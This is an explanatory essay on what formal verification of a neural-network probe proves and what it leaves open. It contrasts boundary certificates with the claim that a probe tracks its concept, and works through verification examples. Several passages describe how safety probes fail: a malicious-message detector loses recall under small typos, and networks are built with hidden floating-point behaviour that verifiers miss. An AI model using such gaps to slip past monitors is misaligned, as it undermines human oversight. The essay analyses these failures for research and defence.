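# What Formal Verification of a Probe's Decision Boundary Does and Does Not Establish

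## Probes, verifiers and the two claims a safety argument needs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, rather than testing for it. Engineers developed it for hand-written software, and researchers now also apply it to neural networks. A probe is a small classifier, often a single linear function, trained to detect a human concept such as "pedestrian ahead" or "this statement is false" from the internal activations of a larger network. Probes interest safety researchers because they offer some view of what a network represents as well as what it outputs. Because probes are small, proving a property of one may be easy even when a proof about the whole network is infeasible.

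A proof about a probe supports a safety argument only if the probe's output also matches the concept the probe is named after. That match is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

### The probe and the encoder beneath it

Take a driving system. A camera produces an image of the road, and the lower layers of a neural network turn the image into a list of numbers, say 512 of them, which later layers use for steering and braking. The layers that do the turning are the encoder, and the list of numbers is the latent. To build a probe for "pedestrian ahead", developers leave the encoder as it is. They collect some thousands of road scenes, have people mark each scene 1 if there is a pedestrian ahead and 0 if there is not, run the scenes through the encoder, and store each latent beside its label. Then they fit a small classifier to the pairs. For a linear probe, the fitted object is a list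 of weights w and a number b, and the answer for a latent z is

p(z) = 1 if w·z + b > 0, and p(z) = 0 otherwise.

Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty for outputs that don't match the labels. The decision boundary is the flat surface in latent space where w·z + b = 0. The probe outputs "pedestrian" on one side and "no pedestrian" on the other.

The probe sees only the encoder's output, so it can't use anything the encoder discards, and it can rely on any feature the encoder keeps that correlates with the concept. If most pedestrians in the training scenes were on striped crossings, a probe that responds to stripes will fit the labels well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, places probes under "concept-based" interpretability, which starts from a concept people already have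 and looks for a part of the network that seems to correspond to it. The review lists two standing difficulties: probes need carefully chosen data for well-defined concepts, and they detect correlations in the activations rather than causal variables. Both difficulties arise because the concept influences the probe only through the labels, and after training only w and b remain.

### What a verifier takes in and gives back

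A verifier takes a network and a specification, which consists of a region of inputs and a property that the network's outputs should have throughout that region. For the pedestrian probe, the region might be every latent within distance r of the latent of one particular street scene, and the property might be that the probe outputs 1. The region contains infinitely many latents, so testing can't check each one, and the verifier has to cover them all at once (for a linear probe, this takes only a little arithmetic). It returns a proof that the property holds, a counterexample (a specific latent in the region for which the probe outputs 0), or an inconclusive result if it runs out of time or its approximations are too coarse.

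A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds for every input in the region. It is complete if, given enough time, it will find a proof whenever the property holds. Safety work needs soundness but can tolerate incompleteness, which leaves some questions unanswered. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) sorts the main techniques along this line. Constraint-based methods, which are complete, translate the network and the property into a system of constraints and solve it. Abstraction-based methods, which the field calls approximate, push a whole set of inputs through the network in one pass. A sound method of this kind may include outputs the network can't produce, but it never leaves out one it can. It may therefore fail to prove a true property, but it never proves a false one.

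Obtaining the specification is harder. Albarghouthi recalls that in 1949 Alan Turing proved a small program correct by showing that it always stops and always returns the factorial of its input. The proof was possible because "factorial" has a mathematical definition to compare the program with. Recognising cats in an image has no such definition, and Albarghouthi calls a proof of this sort unrealistic for deep learning. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) makes the same point about recognising dogs, adding that anyone who could write down when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a network.

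Researchers verify the properties they can formalise, most often robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. Robustness compares a network's outputs with one another, not with the correct answers, so a network can be robust and wrong over the same region.

### Where a probe enters a guaranteed-safety argument

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose the most ambitious plan for using such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, since testers may miss a failure, and that developers should supply a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. Relative to the world model, a verifier then either proves that the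 system meets the specification or gives a sound bound on the probability that it does not.

One of their worked sketches is about driving. The specification is a "rulebook", a set of formal rules ranked by priority. The world model is a set of scenarios, with models of the car, other road users, the weather and the time of day. During the drive, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and keeps to a smaller set of safety rules.

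Suppose one rule reads "if there is a pedestrian ahead, brake". Someone has to give "pedestrian ahead" a mathematical meaning before a verifier can use the rule. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 (none at all) to 7 (a complete encoding of everything people might want). This case fits their level 4, where the specification is written in logic on top of "uninterpreted" neural components, which stand for learned links between human concepts and physical states. A probe can serve as such a component. The rule becomes "whenever p(z) = 1, brake", and a verifier may well prove that the controller obeys it. That proof connects the probe's output to the brakes, but the safety argument still has to assume that the output reflects whether a pedestrian is ahead.

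Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They warn that a measurable proxy can agree with a concept like "harm" in ordinary cases but diverge from it once a system optimises against the proxy. In the car example, a planner that searches for the fastest manoeuvre allowed under the rule will tend to select manoeuvres for which the probe wrongly outputs 0, if any exist, because the rule doesn't require braking in those cases.

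One approach, taken from earlier work by Sanjit Seshia and others, is to specify safety for the whole system. For example, "the car never touches a person" describes positions in the world model, so it needs no formal account of what the perception component should output. This helps, but it moves the difficulty to the proof, which must now cover how people standing in a modelled street produce the numbers that the encoder receives. That requires an observation model, which can itself be wrong.

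Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also show how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a car modelled at ten steps a second, the guaranteed probability after 100 seconds is about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on ε, which has to come from evidence about roads.

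The 2024 paper is a position paper, and its examples run from near-term applications to ones that nobody had yet realised. Bollig's notes grew out of a course taught in 2023–24, but they still give a fair idea of where the part of the programme that concerns probes stood in 2026. Bollig still calls the application of formal methods to neural networks a new field, treats scale as an essential test of any method because networks can have millions of parameters, and counts the correctness of an image classifier among the things that are hard to formalise. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the expert labour of finding proofs. Progress there makes proofs about probes less laborious, but it doesn't supply a definition of a pedestrian. They also hoped that AI systems could help more directly with that problem by proposing specifications, criticising them, and generating cases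 on which two candidate specifications conflict.

### The two claims

Let S be the set of situations that matter, for example every road scene the car may meet, and let E(s) be the latent that the camera and encoder produce in situation s. Let c(s) be 1 if there really is a pedestrian ahead in s, and 0 if there is not. A safety argument that relies on the probe needs both of these:

- The certificate: for all z in region R, p(z) = 1.
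- The semantic claim: for all s in S, p(E(s)) = c(s).

The certificate is a statement about w, b and a region of the latent space. It does not involve the concept c, the encoder or any situation, so it would remain true if the developers renamed the probe "wet road". A probe that outputs 1 for every input has a certificate for every region, but the semantic claim is false for it on every empty street. The size of a verified region alone is therefore no evidence that a probe has the right meaning.

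Deriving the semantic claim from the certificate, even for some of the situations in S, requires two more premises. For a chosen set of situations, the first premise is that all their latents fall inside R, and the second is that there is a pedestrian ahead in every one of them. Then for each situation s in the set, the certificate and the first premise give p(E(s)) = 1, the second premise gives c(s) = 1, and the two agree. The reasoning is trivial, but the certificate contributes to it by covering latents that no one has tested. It establishes neither premise, however, because the first is a claim about the camera and the encoder and the second is a claim about streets.

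A developer might use a weaker version of the semantic claim in a safety case. Missing a pedestrian is worse than braking for a shadow, so the developer might require only that p(E(s)) = 1 whenever c(s) = 1, or that this fail in less than some small fraction of cases. These versions are easier to support, but they all still refer to c.

### An older argument about proof and the world

Computer scientists had this argument about ordinary programs in the 1980s. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, described a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large contingent of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. Smith saw no reason to think that a proof of correctness would have prevented the alarm. Designers base both a program and its specification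 on a model of the world, and this model did not include the moon. A proof shows that the program and the specification are compatible, which Smith proposed calling "relative consistency" instead of correctness. Smith wrote that there was no theory of how the model relates to the world.

A specification can also fail to match its author's intention in a domain as well defined as arithmetic. Smith imagined a program that must split a number C into A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves the program correct, gives it 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the author forgot to exclude 1 in the specification.

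A probe is in a slightly better position than the Thule system. Its labelled scenes come from the world, so c has some effect on its training and on any later test on fresh scenes. But that effect is limited to the kinds of scene that someone thought to collect, and an important kind can be overlooked, as the moon was at Thule.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argued that algorithms can be proved correct deductively because they are logical structures, but that programs running on machines are causal things, and a method that guarantees their performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". Ten computer scientists replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), which called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that it attacked a straw man, since the field had never aimed at an absolute guarantee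 about hardware. Fetzer responded that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field, had written as though it had this aim. He repeated that absolute verification, which is conclusive, cannot apply to physical systems. They allow only relative verification, which is never conclusive.

Fetzer's case is weak as an argument against proving anything about programs. In *Fetzer*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) noted that if a specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that a real program meets it. That refutes the claim that such proofs are impossible, but it also shows that "verified" means little until someone has examined the specification. The two camps were never far apart on the narrower point. In a later column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Nancy Leveson, who had signed the letter against Fetzer, wrote that formal verification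 "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

The most useful reply here is the logician Jon Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Barwise treated verification as applied mathematics, as open to doubt as any other kind, and asked how good the model is in each case. Models of computers are unusually good, but models of the environment and the user are often poor, and many "bugs" turn out to be situations that nobody anticipated.

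The same division applies to a probe. Fetzer's worry is that p on a chip differs from p on paper, because the chip rounds numbers that a proof may treat as exact. Engineers understand this difference well and can bound it. Smith's worry is about how well p's output corresponds to the presence of people in the road, which engineers have much less knowledge to help them assess.

*The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), a draft reply to the controversy, distinguishes two kinds of specification that nearly match the two claims. McCarthy imagined a program that controls landings at an airport. The first kind of specification relates the program's inputs, outputs and internal data, and whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. The second kind requires the airplanes to land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors, obedient pilots and the absence of stray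 aircraft. McCarthy thought that a good enough theory of pilots and airplanes could let someone prove that a program meeting the first kind would also meet the second. For the pedestrian probe, that theory would have to cover streets, light, the camera and the encoder. It would also have to define a pedestrian, and the developers trained a probe because they could not write that definition.

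## A linear probe verified by hand

The certificate, unlike the semantic claim, needs no theory of streets. For a linear probe it takes a few lines of arithmetic, and a latent of two numbers instead of 512 is enough to show them. Let the pedestrian probe have the weights w = (3, 4) and b = −5, and suppose that the encoder turns one street scene, with a pedestrian in it, into the latent z = (3, 2). The probe compares a single number, its score, with zero:

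s(z) = w·z + b = 3 × 3 + 4 × 2 − 5 = 12.

The score is positive, so the probe outputs 1.

### How far the answer holds

If the latent moves by a vector d, the score changes by w·d, which is at most the length of w times the length of d (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The length of w is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the score changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, and 5 is the probe's Lipschitz constant. The score must fall by 12 before the probe's output changes, which takes a move of at least 12/5 = 2.4. The certificate is therefore that the probe outputs 1 for every latent less than 2.4 from z.

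No larger radius would do. A move of 2.4 directly against w leads to (1.56, 0.08), where the score is exactly 0.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, gives the general rule, which is to divide the margin (the winning score's lead over its nearest rival) by the Lipschitz constant times a factor that depends on how distance is measured. The result is the true distance to the decision boundary for a linear probe, but it is usually less than that distance for a deeper network, because the constant describes the steepest slope anywhere and its known value is often an overestimate.

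Verifiers also work with boxes, in which each coordinate may change independently by up to a fixed amount. Both weights are positive, so on the box of half-width 1 around z, the score is lowest at the corner (2, 1), where both coordinates have dropped by 1. The score there is 12 − 3 − 4 = 5, which is still positive, so the answer is constant on this box too. A corner first touches the boundary when the half-width reaches 12/7, about 1.71.

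### A probe with two ReLUs

Some developers use a small network as a probe. Its usual building block is the ReLU, which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one alone: ReLU(a) = max(0, a). Two of them are enough to make verification harder. Let t be one latent coordinate, somewhere between −1 and 1, and let the score be

s = 1.5 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t).

One of the two ReLUs is always zero, so s equals 1.5 − |t|. It never falls below 0.5, so the probe outputs 1 throughout.

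Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, can't establish this. The method carries a lowest and a highest value through the network, with a rule for each operation. For the ReLU, as *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) explains, the rule turns the interval [a, b] into [max(0, a), max(0, b)]. Both ReLUs here get the interval [0, 1], so the lower bound on s is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the verifier must return an inconclusive result. A score of −0.5 would require t to be 1 and −1 at once, but the intervals don't record that both ReLUs depend on the same t. In a simpler example from *ReluDiff* (2020), x is between −1 and 1, and intervals bound 2.1x − 2x by [−4.1, 4.1], although the exact range is [−0.1, 0.1]. Verifiers still use the method because it takes only about two operations for each operation in the network.

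A verifier can get better bounds by keeping track of shared quantities. Albarghouthi describes the zonotope, which represents every value in the network as a sum of common unknowns. In this example, the zonotope bounds are 0.5t and 0.5t + 0.5 for ReLU(t), and −0.5t and −0.5t + 0.5 for ReLU(−t). When the verifier adds the two, the terms in t cancel and the sum lies between 0 and 1. So s is at least 0.5, which is its exact minimum.

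That success depends on the probe. Consider

s = 0.6 − ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − 0.5),

whose true minimum on the same interval is 0.1. The zonotope's lower bound is −0.275. Even the tightest convex shape around each ReLU, a triangle, allows ReLU(t) to be 0.75 at t = 0.5, where its real value is 0.5, and so gives a lower bound of −0.15. Both are inconclusive.

An exact method splits the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU is off (its output is zero) or on (its output equals its input). Within each case the score is linear. The score is 0.6 for t below 0, 0.6 − t for t between 0 and 0.5, and 0.1 for t above 0.5. It is at least 0.1 in every case, so the property holds.

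Solvers automate this split. A satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver searches through combinations of logical cases and linear inequalities. A mixed-integer program gives each ReLU a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on, then minimises the score under linear constraints. Either method finds a counterexample, meaning a latent in the region whose score is zero or less, or proves that none exists.

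The difficulty is that the number of cases can double with each ReLU. A probe with 256 ReLUs has up to 2²⁵⁶ on-off patterns, roughly 10⁷⁷, and the exact problem is NP-complete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes the usual compromise, branch and bound, which splits the problem recursively until easily computed bounds can settle each part. This method suits a small probe much better than the encoder beneath it.

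### Names, scale and units

Renaming the probe's output, say from "pedestrian" to "crosswalk", does not change any certificate. VNN-LIB, the field's common query language, ignores such names too. As Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, the variable names in a query need not match those in the model file, because a query should constrain only the mathematical function. A query can also refer to a hidden layer, so a developer can use the language to state a property of a latent, but not to state that the output means "pedestrian".

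If every pedestrian in the training scenes stood on a crosswalk and every crosswalk had a pedestrian on it, the two concepts would have identical labels, and training the probe under either name would produce the same w and b.

The numbers in a certificate are also less informative than they look, because several of them depend on how the developers write the probe down. The table shows the same probe in four forms, all of which give the same answer for every scene.

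| Form of the probe | w | b | z | Score | Lipschitz constant | Certified radius | Lowest score on box of half-width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4) | −5 | (3, 2) | 12 | 5 | 2.4 | 5 |
| Weights and b times 10 | (30, 40) | −50 | (3, 2) | 120 | 50 | 2.4 | 50 |
| First axis stretched tenfold | (0.3, 4) | −5 | (30, 2) | 12 | 4.01 | 2.99 | 7.7 |
| Axes rotated to line up with w | (5, 0) | −5 | (3.4, −1.2) | 12 | 5 | 2.4 | 7 |

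Multiplying w and b by 10 makes the Lipschitz constant ten times larger but doesn't move the boundary. A low constant therefore has to be compared with the margin before it counts in a probe's favour. Training can leave the size of the weights almost arbitrary. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke trained linear probes for 148 visual concepts, kept only the direction of w, and found that every training set was perfectly separable. When the data are separable and large weights aren't penalised, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so the length of w mostly depends on when the optimiser stopped.

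Stretching an axis is more troublesome because it changes the radius. If the first latent coordinate becomes ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller, every score stays the same, but the certified radius rises from 2.4 to about 2.99. Shrinking that coordinate tenfold would cut the radius to about 0.40. In an encoder made of ReLU layers, a developer can make such changes without altering what the network computes, by multiplying one neuron's output by ten and dividing the weights that receive it by ten. Many developers also rescale each coordinate to a standard spread before fitting a probe, which changes the units again. A radius of 2.4 therefore means little without the units, and two probes on different encoders can't be ranked by radius alone. Standardising every coordinate over a fixed set of scenes removes the ambiguity, but the radius then depends on which scenes the developers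 chose.

Rotating the axes preserves distances, so the radius stays the same, but the box now has different corners, and the lowest score in it rises from 5 to 7. Rotation also matters when comparing probes across networks. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained the same image network many times from different random starts. They compared the probes' answers rather than their weight vectors because each network might use its own axes.

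### From latents to inputs

The certificate covers latents near z, but cameras and users change the input image, not the latent directly. To convert the latent radius of 2.4 into an input radius, a developer needs a bound on the encoder. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant K, a change of size r in the image moves the latent by at most K × r, so the probe's answer stays the same for any image change smaller than 2.4/K. With K = 100, the guaranteed input radius is 0.024. If no finite K is known, the certificate doesn't establish an input radius.

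Known values of K tend to be very large because constants multiply from layer to layer. Twenty layers that could each double a difference give a bound of about a million and a guaranteed input radius near 0.000002. The real encoder may amplify differences much less, and Brau and colleagues call the multiplied bound "overly pessimistic". They also note that standard attention layers, the main component of language models, have no finite constant, unlike ordinary layers. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) calls the exact constant of a full language model computationally prohibitive and uses the product of its layers' bounds instead.

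Published latent certificates cover the part of a network where the bound is manageable. *WARP* (2026) describes a method that repairs a text classifier's mistakes by changing a weight matrix in an inner layer. It then certifies a radius around the internal representation of each repaired example, computed from a margin and the constants of the last two matrices. Because the radius applies to representations rather than text, it doesn't establish which rewordings of the sentence are safe.

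The gap is especially clear in text, because even a one-letter edit can replace one input symbol with another. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how ordinary typos change latents. A language model splits text into tokens, roughly word fragments, and computes a latent at each. The researchers replaced letters with neighbours on the keyboard in 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words, then compared the latents with and without the typo in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the misspelt token, the latent kept its length but turned by 43° to 56° on average. About ten tokens later, the effect had faded to less than 15 per cent of its initial size.

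In the two-number probe, the latent (3, 2) has length 3.6, and a turn of 43° moves it by 2.6, which is already outside the certified radius. If the turn is clockwise, the score drops from 12 to 3.3 and the answer stays the same. A clockwise turn of 56° lowers the score to −0.5, which changes the answer. Neither result contradicts the certificate, because it never covered those latents.

David and colleagues then tested a real linear probe, trained to separate malicious messages from benign ones on 168,440 examples from 29 public datasets. It read Llama's latent at the end of the user's message. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1 per cent of benign messages, it caught 97.4 per cent of malicious ones. After an average of 3.3 character edits per message, mostly near the end, it caught 85.4 per cent. Allowing 5 per cent false alarms reduced this loss from 12 points to 2.8. A nonlinear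 probe at the same position did no better, so the position mattered more than whether the probe was linear. Probes that pooled the latents of the whole message lost at most half a point, and a linear probe that read the latent after a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens lost 0.6 points.

The edits were a stress test, and the researchers don't claim they match what any population of users types. The probe results also come from one model and one layer. Still, the intended concept stayed the same while the answers changed. In a separate check on 594 pairs of responses, a judge model found that the three models had interpreted 94.6 per cent of the edited prompts, including some with a typo in every second word, as requests for the same thing.

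A larger certified radius would not necessarily fix this. In one of their examples, changing "France" to "Crance" in a short question rotated the latent at the reading position by 44.2°, and Llama still answered "Paris". That is more than the average difference of 34.6° between latents of entirely different prompts at that position. A ball large enough to include the changed prompt's latent could easily include latents of prompts with the opposite label, and a probe that gave the same answer throughout the ball would misclassify those prompts.

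### Real numbers and rounded ones

The calculation of 2.4 treats w, b and z as exact real numbers. A deployed probe runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Szász and colleagues give an example in 32-bit arithmetic, where 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0. They argue that verifiers prove facts about the real-number network, which is a different mathematical object from the deployed one. To show that this difference can be exploited, they built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested failed to bound what those networks did once deployed. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found inputs that refuted the robustness claims of a complete verifier.

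*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests how much this matters for ordinary networks. Murray attacked a certifier that applies the same margin test as the hand calculation and does its own arithmetic exactly. For three ordinary image classifiers, a search found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. It found none at the radii used in practice, from 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then altered the classifier of handwritten digits by adding a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and cancelling that amount in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the rounding errors are much larger than the small differences that determine the classification. Of the 9,549 certified test images, 24 had false certificates, although accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33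 per cent.

Murray's remedy keeps the real-number Lipschitz constant and adds a separate bound on the rounding error, so the margin must exceed the Lipschitz bound plus the rounding bound. Using a larger constant instead would not account for rounding, which can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. For the two-number probe the correction is negligible, because the score is still at least 0.05 at a radius of 2.39, and 32-bit rounding error on numbers of this size is closer to a millionth. A certificate should still state which arithmetic it assumes. Roy and colleagues now require every query to declare either a floating-point type or the type "real". By choosing "real", the query's author acknowledges that the result may not hold for the network as it runs.

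Rounding also affects the latents that reach the probe. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), Khatri trained 768 probes on three language models to classify film reviews and spam messages, then changed only the numerical precision and the batch size (the number of texts the hardware processes together). With the coarsest 16-bit format, changing the batch size typically moved a latent by about 1 per cent of its length. Yet when the probes read the end of the prompt, only 0.076 per cent of their verdicts changed between runs. When Khatri used 32-bit arithmetic and varied only the batch size, none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

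Once the models began to generate text, the figure rose to 2.8 per cent by the twentieth generated token. This was mostly because rounding occasionally changed which of two nearly tied words the model chose, after which the two runs continued with different text. Where the text had diverged, 12.9 per cent of verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15 per cent where it matched. Average accuracy moved by only 0.31 points because changes in the two directions nearly cancelled, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed most of them.

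A latent certificate handles the direct part of this well. A 1 per cent shift in the latent (3, 2) moves it by 0.036, far inside the radius of 2.4, and a developer can make the same comparison for every stored latent. The certificate does not cover a run in which the model has written a different sentence. Khatri's tasks were also easy, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they run at low false-alarm rates on harder material where margins are smaller.

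### Accuracy as evidence of meaning

Since neither the radius nor the Lipschitz constant depends on the intended concept, developers usually support the semantic claim with accuracy on held-out labelled examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well that accuracy supports the claim. They trained probes on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using 50 images that contained the concept and 50 that did not. For a concept such as "horse", they then collected 50 images without a horse that the first probe had wrongly marked as "horse" and trained a second probe to detect those images.

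The second probe was trained without any labelled horses, so it learned to detect whatever had caused the first probe's errors, which might be grass or fences. Yet across the 148 concepts, these second probes detected the original concept with 74 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probes and 50 per cent for guessing. The weight vectors of the ordinary and second probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", different concepts that often share a room, had a similarity of 0.44. The ordinary probes were evidently relying on much of the same background.

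A second test replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones that did not contain the concept. The accuracy of the ordinary linear probes fell from 0.83 to 0.55. The encoder, rather than the probe, may be responsible for some of that drop, because images such as a horse in a kitchen are unusual inputs for it. For a safety argument, it hardly matters which of them caused the drop, since the semantic claim is about the two together. Probes trained with outlines of the object did somewhat better on random backgrounds, at 0.59, but reached only 0.63 on the unaltered images.

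The probes still seem to have captured their concepts in part. When the researchers moved latents along the "dog" direction, the network's predictions for dog breeds rose about 70 per cent of the time, while those for most unrelated classes rose about half the time. The training sets were small, and larger ones helped. But a probe can score well while relying heavily on the wrong features, and only test images that show the concept without its usual scenery, or the scenery without the concept, can reveal this. The malicious-message probe in the typo study had the same weakness despite far more data. Its accuracy was above 99 per cent on held-out messages from familiar datasets, but it and four other designs scored only 77 to 81 per cent on datasets absent from training, even with no typos added.

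Certificates can't distinguish the two kinds of probe either. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues scale every weight vector to length 1, so a "horse" probe and its misled counterpart both have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and either may have a wide margin on a photograph of an empty pasture. Brau and colleagues therefore use a measure that counts a test example only if the model both classifies it correctly and has a certificate for it. This measure uses human labels, but only at the test points. Applying a point's label to the rest of its certified region requires a further assumption.

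### Ruling out pockets and finding faults

A linear probe's output being constant near a point is unsurprising, because its boundary is flat and cannot enclose a small pocket of exceptions. The boundary of a probe with hundreds of ReLUs can fold, so a small pocket of latents classified as "no pedestrian" can sit among latents classified as "pedestrian". Random testing may miss such a pocket, but a certificate rules out every one in the region it covers.

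Counterexamples may be even more valuable, because a person can judge them against the intended concept. If the developers suspect that their probe responds to the stripes of a crosswalk, they can take a photograph of a pedestrian on one, let the brightness of the painted stripes vary while every other pixel stays fixed, and use a verifier to check whether the combined encoder and probe always output 1. If the verifier returns an image with faded paint, the same pedestrian and the output 0, the probe is bad, and anyone who looks at the image can see why. A person still has to judge that the pedestrian is there, but nobody has to photograph a worn crosswalk to find the error. If the verifier proves that no such image exists, the developers have ruled out one wrong dependence, on the brightness of the paint in that scene.

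## Certified image classifiers that stay constant while the digit changes

If a labelled example shows that a probe is right about one street scene, and a certificate proves that it gives the same answer for everything nearby, the probe is right about everything nearby only if the correct answer also stays the same. The clearest tests of this inference used classifiers of handwritten digits, where the verified region consists of images that people can look at and identify.

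### Extending a label across a ball

Let x₀ be a labelled point, B the ball of radius r around it, f(x) the classifier's answer at x, and c(x) the right answer. The argument assumes:

- Correct centre: f(x₀) = c(x₀).
- Certificate: f(x) = f(x₀) for every x in B.
- Constant concept: c(x) = c(x₀) for every x in B.

Then for any x in B:

1. f(x) = f(x₀), by the certificate.
2. f(x₀) = c(x₀), because the centre is correct.
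3. c(x₀) = c(x), because the concept is constant.

So f(x) = c(x), and one label is enough to give the answer for infinitely many points. A person can check the centre, and a verifier can prove the certificate. But no verifier can confirm the constant-concept premise by examining f, because that premise is about pedestrians or digits and does not depend on the classifier.

The two-number probe from the last section shows how the argument can fail. Suppose a pedestrian is ahead exactly when the first latent coordinate is greater than 1. The probe is right at (3, 2), and its certificate covers every latent less than 2.4 away, but the true boundary is only 2 away. At (0.9, 2), which is 2.1 from the centre, the probe's score is 5.7 and it outputs "pedestrian", although the street is empty. The argument works only up to the smaller of the two distances, and the developers know only the certified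 distance of 2.4.

Researchers rarely list the constant-concept premise, because common definitions already contain it. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses a "widely adopted" definition of the robustness radius as the distance from a test point to the nearest input that the classifier assigns to a class other than the test point's label. Under this definition, an altered image counts as correctly classified if it keeps the original's label, even if it now shows something else. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) state the premise explicitly in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, writing that most practical work on robustness in computer vision assumes that alterations leave the true class unchanged.

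### Digits that people relabelled

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Around 2019, researchers considered it the one image task on which robustness was close to solved. They usually measured the distance between two images by the largest change to any single pixel, so a ball of radius 0.3 around an image contains every image that differs from it by at most 0.3 at each pixel.

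*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) first showed that the digit itself can change inside such a ball. Their program took a test image and looked for a similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved each pixel of the original towards that target by at most the permitted amount. For the 2020 paper, one of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand under the same kind of limit.

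Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched images. They all gave the same answer on 98 of 100 untouched images. The researchers counted a digit as changed if at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a new one. By this measure, the program changed 21 of 100 digits at a distance of 0.3 and 37 of 100 at 0.4. Hand editing changed 26 per cent at 0.3 and 88 per cent at 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues ran these images through a certified classifier that another group had published. For 87 per cent of the MNIST test images, the classifier's answer was proven to match the test label under every alteration of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that distance, the classifier gave the original label 96 times but matched the people's label only 63 times. On the 50 handmade images, it matched the people's label 12 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits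 would.

The proof was mathematically correct. When the classifier labels the centre image correctly and the certificate holds, it must misclassify any image in the ball that shows a different digit. The figures fit this closely. A classifier that kept the old digit on every image would agree with people on the 63 per cent of program-made images and the 12 per cent of handmade ones that did not count as changed.

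These images were deliberately constructed, so the figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary handwriting would cause such errors. A radius of 0.4 is also large. At 0.5, every ball includes the uniform mid-grey image, which shows no digit, so the constant-concept premise fails for every image in the collection.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

A certificate with a smaller radius does not force these errors, but it can allow others. Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that turns image x into an image of something else. Because pixel distance does not reliably track which digit an image shows, there will usually be images further than ε*(x) from x that still show the same digit. A certificate with a radius below ε*(x) does not cover those images, so the classifier may change its answer on them even though the digit is the same. Raising the radius above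 ε*(x) brings in an image of a different digit and forces the classifier to mislabel it, so for such an x no radius fully protects against both errors.

Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two alterations to a photograph of a tennis ball, measuring each as the length of a vector of pixel changes. The first is nearly imperceptible and has length 24.3. The second replaces the tennis ball with a strawberry and has length 23.2. Any norm ball centered on the photograph that is large enough to include the imperceptible change also includes the strawberry.

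Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that removes this conflict is as hard as classifying the digits. If a measure placed every image closer to all images of the same digit than to any image of a different digit, anyone could classify perfectly by keeping one example of each digit and giving each new image the label of its nearest example.

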